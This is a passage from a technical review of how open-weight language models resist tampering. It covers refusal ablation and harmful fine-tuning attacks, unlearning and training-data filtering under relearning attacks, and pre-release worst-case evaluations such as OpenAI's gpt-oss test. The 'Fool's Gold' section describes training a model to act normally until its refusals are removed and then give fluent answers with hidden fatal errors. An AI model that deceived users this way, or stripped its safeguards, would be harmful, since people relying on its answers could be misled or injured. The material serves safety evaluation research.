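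Refusal aliases and DDO both assume that the attacker cannot get the original, undefended model, since anyone who could would edit that one instead. The researchers tested both defences on models whose undefended weights are already public, using them as stand-ins for new releases. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could also apply DDO to models that users upload. This would protect only copies whose originals are not available elsewhere.

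### False answers after refusal is gone

In *Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026, Russinovich assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and tries to make the resulting model useless. The developer trains the model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical error. Nothing in the answer marks the error. An attacker who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would have to check everything, which is slow and expensive for chemical and biological procedures.

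Russinovich first showed that training can tie a behaviour to a model's attacked state by teaching Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase. The training simulated an edit whenever the model learned the marker. The finished model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. When trained without the simulation, it wrote the phrase in 78.31% of responses before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

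Russinovich then trained eight models to give false answers. Seven met the criteria set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%.

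These figures rely on GPT-4.1 as the judge. A specialist who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its judgements that an answer had a fatal flaw, but also found fatal flaws in many answers it had passed, including answers from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the increase Russinovich attributes to the defence. The effect is still large, but probably smaller than reported.

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and look for details that the answers agree on. A flaw in half of all answers gives little protection against this when the correct details recur and the errors vary. With 64 answers to each request, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 of 24 on the undefended model. On Qwen3.5-27B, it did so for 15 of 24.

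Russinovich tested several kinds of further training on Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning rewarded compliance whether or not the answers were correct, so it left fatal flaws in 53% to 65% of the defended model's answers, compared with 7% to 8% for the undefended model. Fine-tuning on hazardous answers from another model cut the rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 30%. It also raised the share of critical details that were correct from 16% to 38%, still below the undefended model's 53%. The defence is therefore weakest against an attacker who has another source of hazardous information.

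Fool's Gold would look like a failure in most tampering tests. On a set of requests related to weapons and illegal goods, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 on StrongREJECT with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% had a fatal flaw with the defence and 38% without it. An optimiser that maximises StrongREJECT would detect the loss of refusal but not the errors in the answers, so testing this kind of defence requires a separate measure of correctness.

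### What deception costs legitimate users

Supporters of this approach can argue that people who remove a model's refusals have chosen to take the risk, and that a false answer about a weapon is better than a true one. But many people use a copy that someone else edited and shared, and they may not know that the original developer trained it to give false answers. Some people also want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons, such as security work that ordinary models sometimes decline to help with.

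The false answers are meant for hazardous requests, but the defence also made models less accurate on harmless ones. Russinovich tested seven of the models on harmless questions about laboratory protocols. After an attack, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and by 9.8 points on gpt-oss-20b. Even before any attack, the defence made that model give specific wrong values 5.3 points more often, so people using the official release could also be affected. On average, unattacked models did only about one point worse with the defence.

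A procedure that fails can still be dangerous, because an error in a quantity or a safety step could injure the user or people nearby. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models were potentially more dangerous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says that a safe release would need closer checks on the false answers and a notice warning users about modified copies.

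A notice would help people who download the model from the developer, but someone who shares a modified copy can leave the notice out. People who cannot check an answer are the most likely to be misled, while a well-funded group with its own experts has the best chance of spotting the errors. Fool's Gold is therefore better suited to frustrating amateurs than to stopping the most capable attackers, and the harm to uninformed users is a serious reason not to deploy it in its present form. The same technique could also hide deliberately misleading behaviour in a model for other purposes.

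### When an optimiser searches the wrong attacks

Heretic was the most harmful of the five attacks on all eight undefended models in the INSEP study, with an average score of 0.820. On models defended with INSEP, its average fell to 0.081, while the attack on several directions averaged 0.113 and was the most harmful on four of the eight. An evaluator who ran only Heretic would have missed the most harmful attack on those four models. Heretic searches over edits based on the difference between harmful and harmless activations, and INSEP had removed most of that difference, so the optimiser had little left to use.

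If a defence removes the signal that every setting in the search depends on, running more trials may not help. Doubling the budget is a useful check for a search that is too short, but in this case it would bring no improvement and could give false reassurance. The result would support a claim that the model resists this family of edits, but not that it resists other kinds of attack.

A small change to the edit can weaken a defence. Brugere and colleagues tried attacks on Llama-3.2-1B that looked for the refusal signal at several points in the prompt instead of one. The worst harm score with INSEP was 0.328, compared with 0.146 in the original tests. Extending the defence to those points reduced that score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. They did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model.

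Fine-tuning almost completely defeated INSEP and the other defences in the same study. The table compares how well each defence held up against fine-tuning and against attackers who adapted to that defence in some way.

| Defence | Attackers who adapt | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 60% success with repeated estimates | Harm of 0.769* |
| ART | 49–68% success with variants of the edit | 0.762* |
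| INSEP | Harm of 0.328 when the attack looks at more points | 0.717* |
| Refusal aliases | Only new estimates and Heretic's search | 0.716* |
| DDO | 65% success with repeated estimates | Not tested |
| Fool's Gold | Usable procedures for 2 to 15 of 24 requests, depending on the model | Fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30% |

*On Llama-3.2-1B after 100 steps, where the undefended model scored 0.727.

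Defences against fine-tuning have the reverse problem. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested three open models with two attacks that leave the weights unchanged: refusal ablation on the models' internal representations, and malicious instructions combined with prefilled answers. The first model was an ordinary Qwen, the second had learned safe behaviour during pre-training, and the third had a safeguard meant to make it useless if someone fine-tuned it. Harmful responses rose substantially despite the safeguards against fine-tuning. With only three models of different sizes and designs, the study cannot show which safeguard is best, but it does show that success against fine-tuning does not carry over to these attacks, which take fewer resources.

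A defence that defeats every ablation search may still leave a model open to fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues found that the most harmful attack was usually a form of fine-tuning. Evaluators can check for this by adding a short fine-tuning run to any test of refusal ablation. For INSEP, 100 steps on a 1-billion-parameter model were enough.

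## Unlearning and filtered training data under relearning attacks

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. Unlearning and data filtering aim to produce a model that lacks this knowledge, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. Evaluators test these safeguards with relearning attacks, in which they fine-tune the model, usually on text about the hazardous subject, and check whether the missing knowledge comes back.

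### Measuring knowledge that should be missing

The harm score in these tests is the model's accuracy on hazardous questions. Most studies use the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. Capability loss is still the drop in score on a general exam such as MMLU.

The natural comparison for an unlearned model is one trained in the same way on the same data minus the hazardous part. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, defines true forgetting as matching such a model. It distinguishes this from suppressing what a model will write and from weakening its internal representation of the knowledge. None of the families of methods reviewed achieves true forgetting.

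Training a second model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually compare the score with the 25% expected from guessing. This can mislead, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the exam, as O'Brien and colleagues found. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table shows how their own models scored on these "shortcut" questions and on the rest.

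| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the whole exam, which is better than guessing but overstates their knowledge of hazardous biology, because some questions can be answered without it. In a stricter version of the test, the model rates each answer separately and never sees the list of options. The filtered models scored at chance on this version, but the unfiltered model reached only 36%, so the gap between them was just 11 points.

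### Recovered or newly learned

If a model's score rises after training on hazardous biology, the attack may have uncovered knowledge that the safeguard had only hidden, or it may have taught the model new knowledge that the attacker had to supply. An attacker may need very little data to recover hidden knowledge.

Evaluators can test whether a relearning attack recovers facts still in the model or teaches them again by asking about facts that the attack data do not contain. Deeb and Roger proposed this in 2024, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows their design. The researchers split the hazardous facts into groups of 80% and 20% that overlap as little as possible. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on the larger one, and test it on the smaller one. With one recent combination of methods, accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions rose from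 28.0% to 50.5%. The attack data did not include those facts, so most of them were probably still in the model. With a different combination, accuracy on held-out biology questions rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%.

The learning curve, which plots accuracy against training steps, also helps distinguish hidden knowledge from new knowledge. Hidden knowledge tends to return suddenly, while new knowledge builds up as the model sees more material. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 passages could raise accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of eight unlearning methods. That is over 300 more correct answers, too many for the model to have plausibly learned from so little text.

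A control model that never learned the material helps show how much of an attack's effect comes from new learning. Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 26% to 60% and the control's from 30% to 38%. New learning could explain about 8 points of the unlearned model's 34-point rise. The other 26 points probably come from knowledge that the unlearning left behind.

Without a control, fast relearning is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles, then made it unlearn two of the four categories. It needed an average of 252 steps to relearn them. A copy with the same general pre-training that had never learned the sorting task needed 75, and a model with random weights did not learn them within 1,000. General pre-training was evidently enough for fast learning. The pre-trained copy was an imperfect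 control because it was much worse than the unlearned model at the other two categories (34% accuracy against 96%).

A rising score on hazardous questions can also mean that the attack repaired a broken model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning method had cut a Zephyr model's general accuracy to 26.3%. Relearning raised its score on hazardous questions by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%. Without the general accuracy results, the whole 16.5-point rise would have looked like recovered hazardous knowledge.

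### Two main approaches to unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe unlearning as a balance between two aims. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

forget(θ) + λ × retain(θ)

The first term is high when the model still shows the hazardous knowledge, the second is high when the model loses other abilities, and λ sets their relative weight.

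One approach lowers the likelihood of the hazardous text. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step. If this goes on too long, it can wreck the whole model, as happened to the Zephyr model above. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a method that normally trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It uses the hazardous text as rejected answers and supplies no preferred ones. According to Shankar and colleagues, gradient ascent moves the model along a new path instead of back through its original training, and this leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

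The other approach changes the model's internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, so that later layers receive noise. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, also takes this approach. RMU usually preserves general ability well. In tests by Fan and colleagues, RMU models scored 57% on MMLU and NPO models about 45%. But RMU resisted relearning poorly, which Fan and colleagues suggest is because it changes only three layers, while an attacker can train all of them.

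### Eight methods undone within 16 steps

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same hazardous biology texts each time. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65. They ran 11 attacks on each model. Five varied the prompt, and six tampered with the model by changing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it on harmless or hazardous text.

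To choose the best version of each method, they calculated

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original hazardous accuracy − chance)

A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. Representation rerouting cut accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR cut accuracy on hazardous knowledge by nearly as much (0.42) but general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

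| Method | Hazardous accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

ELM (erasure of language memory) looked almost perfect before the attacks, but tampering brought back everything it had removed. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of protection. TAR resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but it scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore consider TAR's resistance unremarkable.

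These attacks used small, fixed sets of settings, so the recovered scores are lower bounds. That hardly matters for ELM, because the attacks had already removed all its protection, but a search over settings might have recovered more from RMU. All the models came from one original model, and others might behave differently.

The results are useful for closed models too, because they suggest that a model that withstands fine-tuning is likely to withstand prompts, at least for attacks like those tested. The better of two kinds of hazardous fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also tried a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of them.

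### Filtering out the knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had the comparison that most unlearning studies lack, because they trained models from scratch both with and without the hazardous text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search looked for 6,178 terms from hazardous biology. It cleared any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training data.
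2. A small language model, trained on documents labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The two stages together used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the main data but used both stages on a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In one test, the keyword search caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so the strong filter probably also removed a lot of harmless biology.

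Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The model trained with the weak filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the model trained without filtering.

The main attack trained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice changing every weight and twice using LoRA. They compared the filtered models with the unfiltered one and with versions of it protected by circuit breakers, some with added latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted tampering best in every comparison except one, an attack that changed the models' activations. It raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it made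 the models better at guessing rather than more knowledgeable about biology.

Training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the circuit breakers had hidden the knowledge and that the filtered models mostly lacked it.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large attack, because extra steps cost so little. They argue that good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker, but once a dataset leaks, others can use it.

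O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers to measure how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is reassuring if the attacker needs only a simple fact, but less so if the hard part is understanding the passage or combining it with others.

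Adding documents full of false information about hazardous biology to the training data did not clearly improve on filtering, and in many tests it raised the models' accuracy. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### How long earlier attacks lasted

O'Brien and colleagues compared the length of their attack with earlier attempts to recover hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The table gives six of the ten earlier studies, including Łucki and colleagues' 2024 attack on unlearned models. This report adds the last column, which is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

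| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| TAR's developers | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

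Each figure is the maximum from any experiment in that study, so the last column may be too high for some studies. Step counts alone exaggerate the differences between attacks. The attack on the filtered models had ten times as many steps as the longest attack by Qi and colleagues, but processed only two and a half times as many examples.

The table shows how long researchers ran their attacks, and most defences failed well before the attacks ended. At least one figure is too low, because Fan and colleagues report attacks with up to 60 examples. Even so, attack lengths vary so widely that a paper can call a method "robust to relearning" whether it survives 15 small steps or 10,000.

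### Why ignorance does not guarantee slow learning

Rosati and colleagues show that a model with no hazardous information does not necessarily take a long time to acquire it, so even perfect removal cannot guarantee that an attack will need many training steps.

Perfect removal of information can be defined as zero mutual information, which means that knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. For data filtering, the two things are the hazardous dataset and the trained weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions.

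A tiny model is enough to show the problem. The input X is either +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the correct answer is the same as X. The model's output is a × X, where a is its only weight, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The error is

½(a − 1)²

Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and reduces the error to zero, taking the model's answers from completely uninformative to perfect. The example also applies to filtering, because the developer could have trained the rest of the model on safe data and never changed a. Therefore, no guarantee based on mutual information alone can rule out relearning in one step.

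Now let the output be a × b × X. A model with a = 0 and b = 1 gives the same outputs as a model with both weights at 0, and neither has any information about the answer. After one training step, the first model again answers perfectly. The second model never learns through ordinary training, because its gradient is zero and neither weight moves.

Information can also be present but slow to recover. Rosati and colleagues prove that moving a harmful example earlier in training can weaken its effect on the model's behaviour, and so make recovery slower, even though the final weights still contain all the information about it.

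The proof does not show that filtering fails in practice. In the toy model, the input already contains the answer, and training only has to connect the two. A question about a particular virus does not contain its answer, so a model that was never trained on the fact has to get it from another source. Even so, the proof means that developers cannot present filtering as a guarantee. They need evidence of how fast the released model can learn the filtered material, including by building on the ordinary biology left in its training data.

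Rosati and colleagues go further in discussing the models from *Deep Ignorance*, calling the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their rescaling experiment supports a weaker claim. On questions outside the training set, rescaling raised the filtered model's final score from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing about 60% of the gap to the unfiltered model. The remaining 6-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only 100 such questions. The researchers did not try the same rescaling on the unfiltered model, so the comparison favours the filtered model's attacker.

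Rosati and colleagues also used a different attack. They trained on exam questions for 293 steps with the simplest training algorithm, while the original attack trained on scientific papers for about 10,000 steps. Their results are a strong reason to repeat the longer attack with rescaled models and to treat the size of filtering's advantage as uncertain. They accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack.

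### Newer attempts at robust unlearning

Fan and colleagues try to make unlearning last by looking for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights do not bring the knowledge back. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), replaces the forget term with its worst value nearby:

minimise over θ: [the largest forget(θ + δ) with δ no larger than ρ] + λ × retain(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The method resembles latent adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes weights instead of activations. For a small ρ, the first term is roughly forget(θ) plus ρ times the steepness of the forget term, so the method penalises weights where a small change would undo the unlearning.

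They tested it on Zephyr-7B with attacks of 20, 40 and 60 hazardous examples, and with up to three passes over 20 examples. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology, averaged over five random choices of examples.

| Method | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |

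SAM helped a lot against attacks with 20 examples but much less against attacks with 60, which are still tiny. An average over five attacks also understates the worst case. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a better result for its own method, BECON, which held accuracy to 36% after an attack with 60 examples on the same model. That result doesn't show what would happen after thousands of examples. Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled, so an attacker might be able to weaken this kind of protection with the rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used.

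Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined unlearned models for hidden knowledge. They estimated each neuron's contribution to a correct answer by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation affects the answer's probability. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores suppress it. If unlearning erased a fact, the support should shrink. In most of the methods they studied, suppression grew much more than support shrank, so the original knowledge seemed to be intact but blocked by neurons that had started suppressing it.

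They also measured how often the model's middle layers favoured the right answer over a wrong one. A model with no knowledge should favour it half the time. After one common unlearning method, some layers favoured it only about 20% of the time. A model has to retain some information about which answer is right to avoid it so consistently, so a score below chance is a warning sign rather than evidence of extra safety.

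Yang and colleagues developed SSIUU, an unlearning method that penalises the growth of suppression. They tested it by unlearning facts about celebrities from 3-billion-parameter models. In their harmful attack, they trained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, tried three learning rates and kept the highest accuracy on the remaining facts. They ran the attack three times and averaged the results. After the 10% attack on Llama-3.2, accuracy was 68% when the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU, 18% with NPO and 15% with SSIUU.

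The first two results are clear evidence of recovery, but the difference between NPO and SSIUU is hard to interpret. Each question had three options, and the test used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed again at random would get about a third right. NPO and SSIUU both scored below that, so neither score is evidence that the attack recovered any knowledge. SSIUU did less well on a test with written answers about invented authors, where the same attack raised its score for overlap with the correct answers from 18% to 32%, although every other method did worse.

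*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage after unlearning and reports less recovery under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, with a slight loss of general ability. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method intended to stop a model from acquiring forbidden abilities in the first place. One of its measures is the highest forbidden score among attacked models that keep at least 90% of a reference level of usefulness, which works like a capability-loss cap.

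### The missing automated sweep

The tests in this section covered far fewer settings than TamperBench's searches, which targeted refusals, not knowledge removal. Yang and colleagues tried three learning rates, and Fan and colleagues varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks by hand and reported one main configuration for the long attack.

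In its tests on invented authors, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* chose the attack's learning rate on the undefended model and used the same rate against every defence. A defence that only changes which learning rate works best for the attack could look robust in this test.

A proper sweep would maximise accuracy on hazardous facts that are absent from the attack data, with a cap on capability loss. It would also vary the amount of attack data and allow the attacker to rescale the weights first. The evaluator would need to run the same search on a model that never learned the material, because a longer search helps any model learn. Without that control, the evaluator could mistake an effective way to teach biology for a failure of unlearning.

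Filtering can also be durable yet remove little of a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer leaves cyberattack material out of a model's training, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. Those scores measure ability before any tampering, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing 10 points. But even if fine-tuning could never restore them, the model would still have most of the ability that the test measures. Much of that ability may come from general programming skill, which a developer cannot filter out without making the model less useful.

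## What a test result can support in a decision to release weights

If a $50 attack removes a model's refusals and leaves its abilities intact, nobody should rely on those refusals once the weights are public. One working attack is enough to establish this, even if later attacks fail. But the result does not show that releasing the model would be dangerous, because a compliant model may lack the knowledge to help an attacker.

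A failed search supports a much weaker conclusion, which is that this search, with its settings and budget, did not find a working attack.

### A release claim and the evidence it needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an attacker who can run 100 fine-tuning trials has at most a 5% chance of removing a model's refusals without reducing its capabilities by more than 10%. An evaluator can test this claim because it specifies the attack, the budget and the limit on capability loss. The evaluator should first run the search on an undefended version of the model, to show that the attack can work, and then run it on the defended model.

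Suppose the evaluator tries 100 random settings and all of them fail. If 1% of the possible settings would succeed, this happens 37% of the time (0.99^100). An attacker who then tried 100 random settings would have a 63% chance of success. So the evaluator's search can fail even on a model that most attackers would break with the same number of trials.

An attacker who tries 100 random settings has at most about a 5% chance of success only if no more than about 0.05% of settings succeed, since 1 − 0.9995^100 is about 5%. To rule out a higher share with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 5,800 random trials with no successes, or 58 times the attacker's budget. A guided search might need fewer trials, but the attacker can use one too.

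Even a strong test result would cover only one attacker and one kind of attack. If ten people tried independently, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%, and that person could share the modified model with everyone else. Some of them might also use a different method, such as the simple attacks described in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Few developers could gather enough evidence for a strong claim of resistance, so it makes sense to base the release decision on something else.

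### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

An evaluator can remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. The release claim then becomes something like "without its refusals, this model helps a novice no more than models anyone can already download". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reflects this reasoning, stating that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

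*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a simple version of the measurement. It estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge exam × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

The safety gap is this figure after the safeguards are removed minus the figure before. The toolkit's developers measured it on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, but their hardware allowed only fine-tuning on the 405-billion-parameter model.

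Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology exam rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. If compliance went from 5% to 95% at both ends of the range, the gaps would be

smallest model: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50

largest model: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77

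The gap widened with model size in both families. In this example, it grows only because the larger model knows more. Testing the intact models alone would not have shown that growth, because most of them scored below 0.05 whatever their size, although Llama-3.3-70B complied more often than the others.

The measure is too rough to show how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. A model that guessed every exam answer and complied with every request would still score 0.25. The exam questions are also harmless, and a model may answer dangerous requests less well. In that case, its score is too high. The toolkit's developers would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

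### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but an attacker might also train it to do more. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b for this risk before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

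They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing general capability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

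| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, sometimes within noise |
| Four outside biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

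In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the test tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. Most of the failures there came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

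OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues say the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered.

The comparison with other open models is fairly convincing, because its main flaw makes gpt-oss look worse. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, which would probably have raised their worst-case scores. The claim that gpt-oss is below High is weaker, because any failure to bring out its full ability makes it look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out of the training data. A budget of millions of dollars makes a large underestimate less likely, but the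 result is still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The result can also go out of date, because people can apply better tools to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. Later developers cannot simply reuse the 2025 comparison. Wallace and colleagues judged that the best models of the time were well below expert hackers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic had reported a closed model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them.

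Comparing each release only with existing models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues point out themselves. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each scoring three points higher on a dangerous-capability test than the best model then available. Each developer can say its release added little, but together they have raised the best score by 30 points. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

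### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI's limit was the hardest part of the gpt-oss assessment to examine from outside. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release. It worked from an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on another model. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

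The review improved the test. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, and it added training data closer to the skill that the test measured. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented.

The sixth request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and still counted as below High. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model came to the threshold. Publishing the threshold before testing avoids this problem and prevents the developer from moving it after seeing the scores.

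### How often developers publish such tests

Few developers publish results from tests of how their models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Documentation for six of the families mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation included tests under tampering, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. They caution that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

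Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since described a similar test of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) dates Inkling's release to July 15, 2026. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons-related and cyber capabilities. It found no help for attackers beyond what existing open models offer. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

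Thinking Machines states that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights, and it used the fine-tuning result in deciding to release. However, its post gives much less detail than OpenAI's account. It omits the scores, the training budget and the names of the comparison models, so readers have to take the word "comparable" on trust. The post also describes training the models to comply, not to become more skilled at dangerous tasks, which would make the test weaker than OpenAI's.

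Other developers try to reduce the dangerous ability itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a sensible approach because refusals can be removed, provided that fine-tuning does not quickly restore the ability.

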